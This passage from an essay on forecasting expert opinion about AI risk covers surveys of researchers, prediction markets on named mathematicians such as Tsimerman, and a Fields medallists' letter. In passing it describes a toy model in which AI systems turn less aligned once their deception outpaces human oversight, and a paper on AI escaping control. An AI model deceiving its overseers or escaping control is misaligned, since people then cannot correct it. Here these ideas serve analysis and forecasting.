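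Finally, the result would depend on Shah, who would judge what each person understands and whether a hedged answer counts as a yes. His list of required concerns would also change as the safety community's views did. At half an hour each, 2,000 interviews would take 1,000 hours a year. Salaries are mostly private, so he would also have trouble finding the right thousand people in industry. Nobody could have settled a bet with the question, but Shah never meant to carry out the survey. He said he cared less about the answer than about understanding what influences it, and the question was good for that purpose.

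### Opinion can change all at once

Some commenters thought Shah's forecast made the change too gradual. One argued that agreement might depend more on emotions and social pressure than on reasoning, and compared it to the closing of offices at the start of the Covid pandemic. The evidence had been available for a while, but offices closed in a rush once people feared being blamed for carrying on. The commenter called this a "belief cascade", which something vivid could set off even if it wasn't good evidence of the risk.

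Sociologists describe cascades with threshold models. Suppose ten researchers will each call a risk serious once enough colleagues have done so. The first will speak before anyone else has, the second needs one person to have spoken, the third needs two, and so on up to nine. The first speaks, the second follows, and soon all ten have spoken. If the second researcher needs two people instead of one, only the first speaks, and public agreement is 10% instead of 100%, even though the two groups are almost identical.

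This makes the date very hard to forecast, because a survey taken beforehand could look much the same in both groups. One entrant thought the chance should be roughly constant each year, since a conference speech or a misbehaving algorithm could set off a cascade of opinion at any time. Shah's 35% over 20 years, spread evenly, would be about 2% a year, starting immediately. Shah agreed that opinion could cascade, but he put very little probability on the early years, because consensus takes time to build and AI in 2020 was too weak to produce a convincing warning shot.

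The Forecasting Research Institute later asked experts, in *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026), about an AI-driven event that kills at least 50 people or does $100 billion of damage. The median expert gave it a 62% chance of happening by 2050, and even odds of happening by 2035 if it happens at all. Experts most often expected it to come from cyberattacks or errors in critical infrastructure. A power cut caused by faulty software could frighten people without teaching them about instrumental convergence. Such an event might make Shah's third test easier to pass but leave the second as hard as before.

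### What surveys can say about the three tests

The best-known survey of AI researchers comes from the group AI Impacts. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, by Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues, reports that 2,778 people who had published at six leading venues answered the survey in October 2023. Grace writes in *FAQ* that 15% of the roughly 20,000 people contacted responded, and that results from a 2024 round are coming.

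The most quoted question is how likely AI advances are to cause human extinction or a similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of humanity. The median answer was 5% and the mean, according to *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026), was 16.2%, so a minority must have given much higher figures. The same paper reports a median of around 50% among people who answered a slightly altered version at a public event at Harvard about the risk. That audience had chosen to attend and answered more than two years later, so the gap reflects who was asked more than any change of opinion.

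Critics suspect that the researchers who answered AI Impacts' survey were also unusual. Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* reports that Thomas Dietterich, a former president of the main American AI association, read the questions and declined to take part because many seemed to assume an "AI-doomer" perspective. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) mentions a possible bias towards researchers who are optimistic about what AI can achieve.

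Grace replies that the invitation mentioned only the future of AI progress, and that 95% of those who answered one question finished the survey. Respondents who had thought little or very little about smarter-than-human machines also gave a median of 5%, so worried enthusiasts can't have produced that figure. This is a good answer to the charge of bias, but it is a problem for using the survey in Shah's second test. People who had barely considered the subject gave the same number as everyone else, so the number doesn't measure understanding.

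Some results of the 2023 survey could survive a biased sample better than others. 70% of respondents wanted society to give AI safety research a higher priority. With a 15% response rate, the share among everyone contacted falls below half only if fewer than 46.5% of nonrespondents agree. They would have to differ from respondents by over 23 points, which seems unlikely given Grace's checks. A much more fragile result concerns Stuart Russell's argument that advanced AI gives you "exactly what you ask for, not what you want". After reading a summary of it, 54% called the problem very important or among the most important in the field. That majority disappears if only 49% of nonrespondents agree.

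*The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) describes a survey by Field that asked when we should build AGI, with options from "never" to as fast as possible. In *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026), 272 experts each picked the three areas of AI risk, out of 24, that worried them most for 2025 to 2030. The most common choice was weapons and cyberattacks, picked by 26.8% of the experts, compared with the 12.5% expected if they had chosen at random.

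| Question | Result | What Shah would still need to know |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of extinction or similar (Grace and colleagues) | Median 5% | Whether they understand the arguments, and whether they would wait |
| Importance of Russell's problem (Grace and colleagues) | 54% very important or higher | Whether they knew the argument beforehand, and whether they would wait |
| Priority of safety research (Grace and colleagues) | 70% want more | Whether they would wait |
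| Best pace of AI progress for the next five years (Grace and colleagues) | 35% slower, 27% current speed, 39% faster | Whether they would wait for a particular problem to be solved |
| When to build AGI (Field, in *The AI Risk Spectrum*) | Answers differ by career | Why they would wait |
| Three most worrying areas (*Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*) | No area above 27% | Whether they would wait |

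Field's question comes closest to Shah's third test, but a person who answers "eventually, but not soon" may be worried about jobs and have no view on whether anyone can control the system. The third test requires only one unsolved concern, and different people can name different ones, so the spread of worries in the last row matters less for it than for the second test, which requires everyone to understand the same few.

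None of these questions separates AGI researchers from the rest, as the first test requires. Grace and colleagues did ask which area of AI people had worked in longest, so someone with the data could try to separate them roughly. They also found that seniority made little difference to how likely people thought an extremely bad outcome was, which is some evidence that Shah's 2,000 leading researchers wouldn't answer very differently. They cite a 2022 survey that bears on Perez's point about language researchers. It found that 36% of the authors surveyed in that field thought AI decisions could plausibly cause a catastrophe this century at least as bad as all-out nuclear war. That is far more sympathy than Perez's one in a hundred, though agreeing that a catastrophe is plausible is much easier than passing Shah's tests.

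Researchers have become more concerned since 2016, when only 49% wanted safety research to have a higher priority. Most of the change had happened by 2022, when 68% did. The rise of two points since then is well within sampling error, since only 263 people answered that question in 2022. A probability as low as 3% for "the majority already exists" would be hard to defend today. But we can't say that the majority does exist, because these questions don't measure how many AGI researchers understand the concerns.

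### Timelines that depend on the wording

AI Impacts has also asked about timelines in nearly the same words since 2016. One question concerns "high-level machine intelligence", when machines can do every *task* better and more cheaply than human workers. Another concerns "full automation of labor", when they can do every *occupation* better and more cheaply. These are the years by which respondents overall gave each a 50% chance:

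| Survey | Every task | Every occupation |
|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 2061 | 2136 |
| 2022 | 2060 | 2164 |
| 2023 | 2047 | 2116 |

An occupation is made up of tasks, so the dates predicted for tasks and for occupations should be close, yet in 2023 they were 69 years apart. Grace and colleagues don't know why. Only the question about tasks included an instruction to assume that science would continue without major disruption. The question about occupations came after several about particular jobs, such as surgeon and truck driver, and after respondents had tried to think of one of the last jobs that machines would take over. Thinking first of a job that is very hard to automate may well lead people to give a later date.

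The wording of the question can even change the direction of a trend. Between 2016 and 2022, the date researchers gave for tasks moved one year earlier, while the date they gave for occupations moved 28 years later. Two people who bet on whether researchers' timelines would shorten over that period could both have claimed to win.

The form of the question also affects the forecast. AI Impacts asked half of the respondents for the year by which an event would have a 50% chance of happening, and the other half for the chance that it would happen within a given number of years. In 2023 the first group put machine intelligence 17 years away, and the second put it 34 years away. The combined estimate in 2022 was 37 years, so it fell by 20 years or by 3, depending on which half of the 2023 sample is used for comparison. Both halves gave a shorter estimate than in 2022, so the shift was probably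 real, but its size is uncertain.

Scott Alexander, in *Through a Glass Darkly*, suggests that most respondents had no settled opinion and made one up on the spot. He compares them to people in a 2010 poll, who were more likely to support military service by "gays" than by "homosexuals". A researcher who works on robot arms may never have thought about when machines will do everything, so a slightly different question can get a very different answer.

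Alexander also suspects that people choose a number of years that sounds reasonable, whatever year it is. "Thirty years" makes a milestone sound hard but possible, and few people will hold the speaker to it. Between the 2016 and 2022 surveys, predicted dates would have slipped by six years if everyone had done this, and not at all if nobody had and there had been no news. The median slip for 32 milestones was three years. Anyone predicting the next survey should therefore allow for dates to drift later even if no researcher becomes more sceptical.

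Analysing the answers adds more uncertainty. Adamczewski (2024) points out in *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?* that analysts have to fit a curve to each person's few answers and then combine the curves, and that both steps involve judgement. Suppose three researchers put the chance of some event by 2040 at 90%, 20% and 10%. Their mean is 40% and their median is 20%. AI Impacts uses the mean, so a few confident people can move its result a lot.

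### A panel that answers repeatedly

AI Impacts sends researchers new invitations for each survey, and only about 6% of the people in its 2022 sample had answered in 2016, so a shift between surveys may come partly from a change in who answered. The Forecasting Research Institute's Longitudinal Expert AI Panel surveys the same people about once a month. It began in June 2025 with 339 experts, including computer scientists, economists and people who work in industry or on policy, alongside superforecasters and members of the public. Murphy and colleagues report that experts spent a median of 44 minutes on each of the first three surveys and wrote over 460,000 words explaining their answers.

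The institute published its first comparison over time in June 2026, from a survey in April and May. Despite the title, *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines*, the question it repeated was about the size of AI's impact and not the date of AGI. Panellists placed AI's likely effect by 2040 on a scale where 7 is the technology of a decade, like credit cards, 8 is the technology of a century, like electricity, and 9 is the technology of a millennium, like agriculture. These are the average levels for people who answered both times:

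| Group | Summer 2025 | Spring 2026 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Experts | 7.86 | 8.06 | +0.20 |
| Superforecasters | 7.50 | 7.89 | +0.39 |
| Public | 7.18 | 7.25 | +0.07 |

Experts moved up by an average of a fifth of a level in nine months. Individuals moved more than this average suggests, because some rises and falls cancelled out. The Forecasting Research Institute found that 15% of participants rose by more than a whole level and 11% fell by more than one. The share of experts who thought the technology of a century was the most likely outcome rose from 38% to 53%.

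The panel's median years for AGI were 2050 for experts and 2047 for superforecasters. The institute had no earlier answers to compare these with, so we can't tell how far they have moved, but they can serve as a baseline for later comparisons. Both years assume that the panel will recognise AGI before 2100, which each group gave an 80% chance. Someone who gave the median expert's answers would therefore see only a 0.8 × 50% = 40% chance of the panel recognising AGI by 2050, and that chance would reach 50% in the late 2050s.

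The institute's summary describes the question in two ways. The main text compares AI with a 90th-percentile professional. A footnote refers to the first year in which AI outperforms the *top* human on the vast majority of non-physical tasks, and doesn't mention agreement among the panel. A reader who sees only the footnote will think 2050 is the date of a more demanding event.

### Twenty-three per cent of what?

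An earlier panel question led to a dispute about this kind of prediction. The institute described slow, moderate and rapid AI progress up to the end of 2030, and asked what percentage of panellists would then choose each as the best match. The average answer for "rapid" was 23%, which the institute first reported as a 23% chance of rapid progress.

Yarrow Bouchard noticed the problem, and titotal, in *Explaining a subtle but important error in the LEAP survey*, worked it through. Suppose a panellist thinks there is a 23% chance of rapid progress. She expects the panel to recognise it 90% of the time if it happens, and to see it wrongly 20% of the time if it doesn't. Her probability that the panel's verdict will be "rapid" is

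0.23 × 0.9 + 0.77 × 0.2 ≈ 36%,

although she believes in rapid progress itself at only 23%.

The panel's question instead asked for a share of people. Suppose she expects 90 out of 100 panellists to choose "rapid" if progress is rapid, and 20 if it isn't. Her best answer depends on how the institute scores it. If the penalty is the squared error, she should give the probability-weighted average, which is again 36%. If it is the absolute error, she should give 20%, the share she expects in the more likely case. The institute used squared error, but titotal doubted that many people would work this out at the end of a question three and a half pages long. At least one superforecaster admitted misreading the question.

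The institute corrected its report and *Introducing LEAP* (2025), its launch announcement. Both now say that the average expert expects 23% of panellists to choose the rapid scenario. But the institute defended the question as a way to score its forecasters, since people may still disagree in 2030 about how fast progress was, while anyone can count the panel's votes. Ezra Karger of the institute added that the format is useful with a panellist who will call progress rapid whatever happens, because that person can still forecast honestly what colleagues will say. He also said the error did not greatly affect the report's main findings.

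The first defence is sound, and it applies to any bet on expert opinion. But titotal points out that the same answer of 50% could come from someone who thinks rapid progress is as likely as not and trusts the panel to recognise it, or from someone who thinks the panel will answer at random. titotal suggests asking directly for the probability of rapid progress, and then asking a second question about the panel's vote that the institute can score.

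Bouchard also objected that even the slow scenario was ambitious, since it included household robots that could load a dishwasher, and that panellists had no slower option. The institute answered that "best match" covers anything slower, and agreed to include that phrase when reporting the result. It added that some respondents thought the slow scenario had already arrived. People who disagree that much about the present could give the same forecast but mean different things by it.

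### A version of Shah's question that could resolve

People betting on Shah's question now could replace his interviews with a survey. Respondents would pick the correct description of each of Shah's three concerns from a short list, which would test their understanding without relying on anyone's judgement. They would then say whether they would support finishing the training of a superintelligent system while any of the concerns was unsolved. The bettors could select academics by citation count and industry researchers by authorship of papers from leading companies, as a substitute for salary. They would agree on the wording, the list of names and how to count "don't know" answers before sending any invitations.

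This would be cheaper than using 1,000 hours of Shah's time every year. AI Impacts paid about 2,000 people $50 each, or about $100,000 in total. At its response rate, 2,000 invitations would bring in only 300 answers, perhaps 200 of them from people who do AGI-related work. The margin of error would be about 7 percentage points either way, so a result of 53% couldn't show that a majority of all the AGI researchers on the list agreed. The two bettors could still use the published figure to settle the bet if their terms said it was about the survey.

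## Predicting what named scientists will do

A survey like the one Shah imagined in *Amplify Rohin’s prediction on AGI researchers* takes a lot of work, so some question-writers ask instead about things anyone can see, such as whether a particular scientist will change jobs, publish a paper, sign a statement or admit to having been wrong. One news report can confirm a job change.

It is hard to know what a scientist's change of work shows about their beliefs. A mathematician might start working on AI safety because they fear for humanity, want the salary, or enjoy mathematics less than they used to. Most people who are afraid carry on with their ordinary work.

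We learn much more about whether a mathematician is worried about AI when they move into AI safety than when they don't. Suppose half of leading mathematicians think AI seriously threatens humanity, and that in a given year 6% of them move into AI safety, while 1% of the rest do so for other reasons. If one of these mathematicians moves, the likelihood ratio is 6 to 1, and the probability that they are worried rises from 50% to 86%. If they don't move that year, the ratio is 94 to 99, and the probability falls only from 50% to 49%.

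Other acts are unreliable signs of what people believe, for different reasons. Signing something takes a minute, so people who are barely worried will sign things they would never change careers for. Recanting in public hurts people's pride so much that many who have changed their minds will never do it.

### A year of safety research by a Fields medallist

Metaculus' *Will a Fields medalist have spent at least a year trying AI* (2024) opened for forecasts on 12 March 2024. The Fields Medal is the most prestigious prize in mathematics. It goes to at most four people under 40 every four years, and only 68 people have received it. Forecasters predict whether at least one medallist will have spent a year or more trying AI safety research before each of three dates.

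| Before the start of | Autumn 2025, 19 forecasters | June 2026, 24 forecasters |
|---|---|---|
| 2026 | 1% | Resolved to no |
| 2030 | 20% | 21% |
| 2036 | 44% | 49.9% |

The "no" covers the period up to the end of 2025, and it surprised nobody.

The question is well designed in some ways. The list of medallists is short and public, and their careers get reported. The one-year minimum excludes a medallist who reads a few papers and loses interest. The word "trying" means nobody has to judge whether the research was any good.

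But it takes only one medallist to produce a yes. Suppose 50 medallists are still working, and each has the same independent chance *p* of spending a year on AI safety before 2030. A 21% chance that at least one does so means

1 − (1 − *p*)⁵⁰ = 0.21,

which gives *p* ≈ 0.5%. A forecaster could therefore say 21% while thinking that any particular medallist had about one chance in 200. A yes would tell us about the most willing person on the list and very little about the others.

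The list also grows. The question can resolve to yes because a medallist turns to AI safety, or because the prize goes to a mathematician who was turning to it anyway. In the second case nobody has been persuaded of anything. Before the 2026 awards, a trader commenting on Manifold's *Who will win the 2026 Fields Medals?* thought of opening a market on whether the four winners would be Wang, Pardon, Deng and Tsimerman. Those four did win. Jacob Tsimerman had already co-written a paper on how AI could kill everyone. A forecaster who gave him a 60% chance of the medal, and then a 40% chance of spending a year on safety, would have reached 24% from him alone. (It is easy to choose such numbers afterwards, of course.)

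### Tsimerman's change of course

Tsimerman is a professor at the University of Toronto who helped prove the André–Oort conjecture, which links number theory and geometry. According to Znews' *Thấy gì khi siêu sao làng Toán học đầu quân* (2026), he long doubted that AI would become as strong as it has, but changed his mind in 2022 after trying ChatGPT. He thought that if it could talk about chocolate and write poems, it could probably learn to talk about mathematics. In 2025 he co-wrote *A Taxonomy of Omnicidal Futures Involving Artificial Intelligence*, which describes scenarios where either people misusing AI or AI escaping control kills all or almost all of humanity.

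His working life changed more slowly. In Quanta Magazine's *Sometimes Being First Means Seeing the End Before Anyone Else* (2026), Tsimerman says that two years earlier he had let himself become obsessed with winning the medal while he was still young enough. He picked projects he thought would impress the judges, and posted 11 mathematics papers in 2024 and 2025. By the time he won, he had stopped taking graduate students and had shifted his research towards AI safety. Someone watching only his employment would have seen no sign of concern for about four years after he tried ChatGPT.

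He received the medal in Philadelphia on 23 July 2026 and told a press conference the same day that he was about to join OpenAI. BetaKit reported that he had told the Toronto Star that AI safety was the most important question of our time and that the best place for him to work on it was inside a machine-learning laboratory. Qubit's *Elnyerte a matematika Nobel-díját, aztán bejelentette, hogy az OpenAI-hoz igazol* (2026) reports his view that people currently ask the model to be good, check whether it is, and more or less stop there if it behaves for long enough. He wanted stricter tests, in which a model cannot carry out certain operations until other conditions hold, though he admitted that this was much easier said than done.

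In September he founded a non-profit instead, the Mathematical AI Safety Institute (MAISI). Jackson's *„Ich habe Angst um unsere Sicherheit“* names the co-founder as Andrew Critch of the Center for Human-Compatible AI, where Shah worked in 2020. The first $10 million came from Coefficient Giving, formerly Open Philanthropy. The institute plans to cooperate with OpenAI and other laboratories. It will bring up to 30 mathematics faculty members to the San Francisco Bay Area for a semester, according to *Fields-winning Canadian math researcher launches AI safety institute* (Hemmadi, 2026).

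In August, a market on whether Tsimerman would work for OpenAI would have looked almost settled, since he had told reporters he would. About seven weeks after the announcement, he had a different plan. This didn't affect the Metaculus question, which is about an activity rather than an employer.

### When the year would be complete

Metaculus' administrators would have to decide when Tsimerman's year began.

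| Possible start | What he was doing | One year later |
|---|---|---|
| Summer 2025 | Publishing the paper on omnicidal futures, but working mostly on mathematics | Summer 2026 |
| First half of 2026 | Shifting his research towards AI safety | First half of 2027 |
| September 2026 | Founding the institute | September 2027 |
| January 2027 | Starting its first full research semester | January 2028 |

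The earliest start date is hard to defend because he was still finishing a long number-theory paper in August 2025. The second has another problem: part of that year came before the medal, and a strict reader might want the whole year to come after it. The 2030 deadline doesn't require choosing between the start dates, since even the one in the last row leaves almost two years to spare. He could stop for a year, start again on 1 January 2029, and still meet the deadline.

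A fairer worry is whether leading an institute counts as research. Directors hire people and raise money, and this institute is still looking for funders. But Tsimerman is the *scientific* director, and Be Giant's *Canada’s star mathematician races to help establish safe superintelligence* describes plans for seminars and working groups like those of a university department. In it, he says his focus is "squarely on the science of superintelligence". It would be odd to rule that he was not even trying to do research. However, a medallist who visited the institute for one semester would have done only about half the required year.

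The 21% figure predates the medal, so it is badly out of date. If there is a 90% chance that Tsimerman completes a year by the end of 2029, and a 95% chance that the administrators count it, the combined chance is 86%. The possibility that another medallist does it raises this to perhaps 87%. The forecast for 2036 cannot be lower than the one for 2030, so the 49.9% is out of date too. A "no" would most likely result from his returning to mathematics early. Hemmadi reports that he took leave from Toronto, which is easier to reverse than a resignation. At the end of November he was still arguing, in *We Don’t Know How AI Systems Work. Mathematics Can Help* (Tsimerman, 2026), that mathematics is critical to understanding the theory behind a technology.

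### Pay, and the end of mathematics

Globes' *כוכב המתמטיקה שחושש מבינה מלאכותית אך הצטרף ל־OpenAI* (2026) points out that AI companies can offer salaries and share options that are hard to imagine. It dismisses pay as a motive, arguing that people who cared most about money would not have become mathematicians. That may be true of mathematicians in general, but those who leave for AI companies will include most of the ones who do care about money.

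We have better evidence about Tsimerman himself. As a graduate student he spent two months at the trading firm Jane Street and worked part-time for another investment firm, then chose mathematics because he found the research freer. In 2026 he passed over a job at one of the best-funded companies in the world to start a non-profit. We don't know what finance or that company would have paid him, but someone seeking the highest salary would not have made these choices.

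The other rival explanation is harder to dismiss. Tsimerman expects AI to be better than mathematicians at mathematics within two years. He told Quanta Magazine that when you are deep in a problem "you just want to win". He has also warned that many people who enjoy solving problems may give up mathematics if machines do it better. Someone who believes this has a good reason to leave the field even if AI is safe. But the order of events counts against this being the whole explanation. His paper on human extinction came out in 2025, when AI still struggled with school-level competition problems, and AI began to prove serious research results only in early 2026.

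Other mathematicians may join AI companies without worrying about existential risk (x-risk), or worry about it without changing jobs. In *Mathematicians are Feeling the Doom*, an academic mathematician writes that people who have run leading research groups for decades are joining OpenAI "without even having considered x-risk for five minutes". The writer also reports persuading about 20 acquaintances, mostly by talking to them, that the chance of doom is above 5%. None of them had to change jobs to be persuaded. If this is typical, a count of mathematicians moving to AI companies would mostly measure the job market and would miss many of the people who are worried. The Metaculus question is a better measure of concern because it is specifically about safety research.

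Famous names can also mislead people about what a move will achieve. BetaKit quotes the machine-learning professor Luca Ambrogioni, who compared OpenAI's new hire to "hiring Lionel Messi as project manager". A medal for number theory is some evidence of general ability, but not that safety is the kind of problem such ability can solve. Fame may still matter by influencing others. The day after the ceremony, Tsimerman told Understanding AI that he was using the publicity to steer people into AI safety (*Mathematicians are grappling with the possibility that AI might eclipse them*).

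Money can also have an indirect influence. The institute's first funder has paid for AI safety work for years, and people who want eminent scientists to study AI risk can fund them to do it. The scientists' work is just as real, but it is weaker evidence that such scientists would have turned to the subject unprompted.

### Saying "I have changed my mind"

A recantation seems to avoid these problems, since the person states the belief outright. Manifold's *Which of the following AI pundits will publicly recant the belief* covers four people, who have until the start of 2028 to recant. For a recantation to count, the person must say publicly that they used to believe one thing and now believe something substantively different. These were the prices in September 2024, when only a handful of people had traded.

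| Person | Belief to recant | Price of yes |
|---|---|---|
| Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist | Pure neural networks are not capable of general intelligence | 55% |
| Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks | Near-term existential risk is a serious concern | 50% |
| Yann LeCun | Existential risk is very low | 30% |
| Eliezer Yudkowsky | Existential risk is very high | 29% |

If the four were independent, the chance of at least one recantation would be

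1 − 0.45 × 0.50 × 0.70 × 0.71 ≈ 89%.

A price of 30% seems far too high. For LeCun to recant, he must change his view and also say so in roughly the required form. The price would be right if, for example, he had a 60% chance of changing his view and then a 50% chance of announcing it. But people often change their minds in small steps, none of which seems worth announcing, and may end up believing that they always held the new view.

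The wording also leaves some of them room to argue that they were not wrong. If a language model proves a great theorem with the help of a program that checks proofs, Marcus can say, perhaps correctly, that the combined system was not a *pure* neural network and that he was right all along. The word "near-term" gives Hinton similar room, because he could come to expect the danger later without thinking it any less serious.

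The question-writer also chose people who are known for holding the belief. They have more at stake in it than almost anyone, so they may be the last to give it up. If LeCun never recants, we can't conclude that ordinary researchers haven't changed their minds, and if he does, they may well have changed theirs years earlier.

### Tao's paper and Cowen's challenge

A question about a paper avoids some of this, because scientists publish papers anyway. The Manifold market *Will Terence Tao publish a Math paper* would resolve to yes if Tao published a paper by the end of 2027 explicitly acknowledging that AI had solved a result. At one point a trader offered to buy yes shares at 33%. It resolved to yes on 6 November 2025, more than two years before the deadline.

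In May 2025, the market's creator defined its terms in response to traders' questions. A "result" was a complete proof of any lemma, proposition or theorem, "AI" was software that can generate proofs automatically, and a preprint counted as a publication. Each definition made the event easier to achieve than the market's title suggests. A lemma can be a minor step in a long argument, so the market could resolve yes even if AI hadn't solved anything mathematicians cared about. One trader had pointed out that under a loose enough definition of AI, some earlier computer calculation by Tao probably qualified already.

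The terms could reasonably rely on Tao's own acknowledgement, because mathematicians routinely give credit for proofs and he would almost certainly mention using one from an AI system. But people can use a tool while holding almost any opinion about its dangers. Ten months after the market resolved, Tao signed a public protest against the way AI companies were treating mathematics.

Acknowledgement was much less likely from the economist Tyler Cowen. On the podcast EconTalk, he said he had asked many well-informed people for a mathematical model of how AI is supposed to end the world, and that in 20 years nobody had made one. He contrasted this with Covid and climate change, where people can look at the models and decide whether they like them. *Will Tyler Cowen agree that an 'actual mathematical model' for AI X-Risk* presents a market that would resolve to yes if he publicly acknowledged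 by 15 October 2023 that such a model existed.

Cowen was therefore both the challenger and, in effect, the judge. Even if somebody published a good model, the market would resolve to no if Cowen never heard of it or said nothing about it. A commenter built a simple model in which AI systems become better aligned at first, then rapidly less aligned once their skill at deception exceeds people's ability to oversee them. The commenter sent it to Cowen and reported that Cowen agreed it was cool but not actual evidence. That reply doesn't settle the market's question, because Cowen had asked for a model, which doesn't have to be evidence. He also replied privately, and the terms required a public answer.

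### When the person named can read the question

A forecast about one person differs from a forecast about GDP because anyone who reads the question can write to the person and try to change the answer, as the commenter's email shows. In Cowen's case this was harmless and probably good, since he had asked for models and somebody made one. But traders who predict what Cowen will say must also predict who will lobby him and how he will react.

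The person named in a market can also trade in it. Suppose a market on whether a pundit will recant sells yes shares at 30 cents each. The pundit could buy 10,000 shares for $3,000, post a two-sentence recantation and collect $10,000, a profit of $7,000. The stakes in the Manifold market are too small for anyone to bother. A real-money market should be about an act that takes too much work to be worth doing just for the winnings. A year of full-time research probably meets that standard, but a social media post doesn't.

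A person who would never manipulate a market may still know far more than the forecasters. Tsimerman learned in January 2026 that he had won the medal, a few days after telling his wife he suspected it, but the public didn't find out until July. In between, Metaculus forecasters put the 2030 question at about 20%, while a few people knew that a mathematician moving into AI safety was about to join the list. That knowledge would have been valuable on a real-money market.

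A scientist may also dislike being the subject of a prediction. Some would enjoy proving a crowd wrong, and others might feel pressure to do what everybody expects. Nobody can measure this effect from a single case, because we never see what the scientist would have done without the prediction.

### A resignation that counts as a change of mind

Manifold's *Will AI xrisk seem to be handled seriously* asks about the world as a whole, but one of its conditions depends on one man. The market closes at the end of 2026, and the price was 23% in November 2025. Its creator expects a yes to need all of the following, unless something equally powerful turns up:

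- The leading AI companies acknowledge existential risk as a central concern, for example with research teams and long passages in documents for politicians.
- Something stops a single reckless developer, such as progress towards an international body with the power to prevent it.
- LeCun comes to take existential risk seriously, *or* no longer has much influence over the matter at Meta.
- The people in charge take seriously the lessons of *Worlds Where Iterative Design Fails*, an essay about dangers that developers can't remove by trial and error.

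LeCun left Meta around the turn of the year, which meets the third condition whichever side is right about his last day. He left to start another AI company, and he did not have to change his mind about anything to do so.

The condition is defensible because the creator wanted to know whether a powerful company would take precautions, and for that purpose whether Meta listens to LeCun matters more than what he thinks. But the condition only removes one known sceptic, and his successors need not be more worried than he was. A condition about Meta's behaviour, such as publishing a plan for catastrophic risks that outsiders could check, would have been a more direct test.

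The effect on the forecast could be large. Suppose a trader thought the four conditions were independent and gave them probabilities of 80%, 15%, 50% and 40%, in the order above. The probability that all four hold would be 2.4%. Once LeCun leaves, the 50% for the condition about him becomes 100%, and the combined probability doubles to 4.8% even though no one has become more careful.

The second condition is the hardest to meet. In June 2026 Metaculus forecasters gave only a 12% chance of a treaty on AI between the United States and China before 2030. They gave a 49% chance that a new AI safety organisation with at least three G7 members would form before 2029. These figures are a rough guide at best, because the market requires only "active progress" towards a body with real power, and the condition would also be met if every plausible developer were already taking the risk seriously.

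The creator also made an unusual promise about judging. If safety researchers point out severe gaps in the four conditions, the market will resolve to no. If they persuade the creator that AI is more dangerous than the creator had thought, the market will still resolve to yes, because the creator will judge by the level of risk that the original conditions implied. This protects traders from changes in the creator's opinions. But at the end of 2026 the creator will have to remember how worried they were when they wrote the conditions, and traders have to guess.

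### Twenty-five signatures

The biggest public intervention by leading mathematicians took a form that none of these questions covered. On 8 September 2026, OpenAI announced that an unreleased model had solved the Navier–Stokes problem, one of the most famous in mathematics. Three days later, 25 Fields medallists published *A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics*. They ranged from Pierre Deligne, who won the medal in 1978, to Yu Deng, who had won it that July (The Straits Times, *Top maths prize winners warn AI race is threat to field*, 2026). More than 7,000 people had signed within a week (Proofs and Prompts, *Two responses to “A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics”*, 2026).

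The medallists accepted that AI can now solve major open problems, but they objected to companies using those problems as a benchmark, because solving a problem is only "a tool and proxy" for understanding. Hugo Duminil-Copin, one of the signatories, compared using AI to solve a problem to dropping someone on the summit of Everest by air, which is very different from climbing it (Hindustan Times, *Top mathematicians are outraged by OpenAI’s methods*).

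This is attention from leading scientists, and it uses the vocabulary of AI safety. But the misalignment in the title is between the goals of companies and those of mathematicians, and the harm is to intellectual work. A person could sign it while thinking that AI will never threaten anyone's life. Signing it would not be evidence about Shah's second or third test, and it has no bearing on the Metaculus question.

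Suppose someone had asked in 2024 whether ten Fields medallists would sign a statement calling AI a serious danger before 2027. The declaration describes "a general threat to intellectual work". It also places this threat among wider alignment problems that affect all of society, according to the text in Digi24's *Cei mai mari 25 de matematicieni ai lumii avertizează asupra amenințării AI*. One judge would say yes on that basis, while another would say the question was obviously about catastrophe. Even the count could be disputed, since the Hindustan Times article gives the number of medallists as 24.

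Individual signatures are no easier to interpret. In July, Deng described himself as "on the more optimistic side" and predicted that AI would help mathematicians instead of replacing them. He signed seven weeks later. He could have done so without changing his mind, since a person can expect AI to be useful and still object to how companies are using it. But someone predicting from his July remarks whether he would sign would probably have guessed wrong.

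A missing signature is even harder to interpret. According to *25 Fields-Medaillen gegen das Benchmark-Rennen* (Cornelißen, 2026), Tao wrote that the medallists had drafted the text within a week and had no time to consult widely. So a medallist whose name is absent may have refused, been on holiday or never been asked. Timothy Gowers decided against signing, which we know only because he explained his decision in a post, *Why I didn’t sign the Fields medallists’ letter* (Gowers, 2026).

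Self-interest could also explain the medallists' objections, just as pay could explain why a scientist takes a job. The Hindustan Times article asks whether the mathematicians are "talking their own book", that is, defending their own position. To some extent they must be, since AI is devaluing what they do best. But medallists have safer jobs than anyone else in mathematics. Jeremy Avigad of Carnegie Mellon told Understanding AI that people early in their careers are generally more anxious. Timothy Nguyen, a mathematician at Google DeepMind, has the opposite interest. He replied that the medallists' objections "will not age well", because mathematicians have changed their idea of understanding before, for example when they accepted computer-assisted proofs.

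A broader question, such as how many Fields medallists would publicly criticise AI companies before 2027 on *any* grounds, would have covered the declaration. A judge could have sorted the criticisms by subject afterwards. The total would have been easy to establish, give or take one, and arguments about the sorting wouldn't have delayed the result. The total would still have been very hard to forecast. The medallists were responding to a particular achievement, so a forecaster in 2024 would have had to foresee that AI would solve problems of that size within two years. Someone who gave that a 10% chance, and a 30% chance that 25 medallists would then protest together, would have given the declaration a 3% chance.

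## Judging how much a result should change minds

Someone who gave the medallists' declaration a 3% chance has not necessarily made a mistake, since about one in 33 events with that probability should happen. A result can also surprise a forecaster for reasons that have little to do with their general view. For example, Christiano's 8% forecast for an olympiad gold was only loosely connected to his gradualism.

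A list of predictions gives a fairer picture than a single one. *Hurtling through 2026* (2026) scores ten predictions its author made about what AI would not do that year. The author was 80% sure that AI would not play Pokémon as well as a typical ten-year-old, but Claude models had finished two Pokémon games by the end of June. If each of the ten predictions had an 80% chance of being right, two failures would be normal, so this result alone doesn't show that the author was overconfident.

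### How many questions it takes

If one forecaster gives every question a 60% probability, another gives 40%, and 60% is correct, the better forecaster has an expected lead of three bits after 26 independent questions, as calculated earlier. The worse forecaster will still be ahead by luck about 11% of the time.

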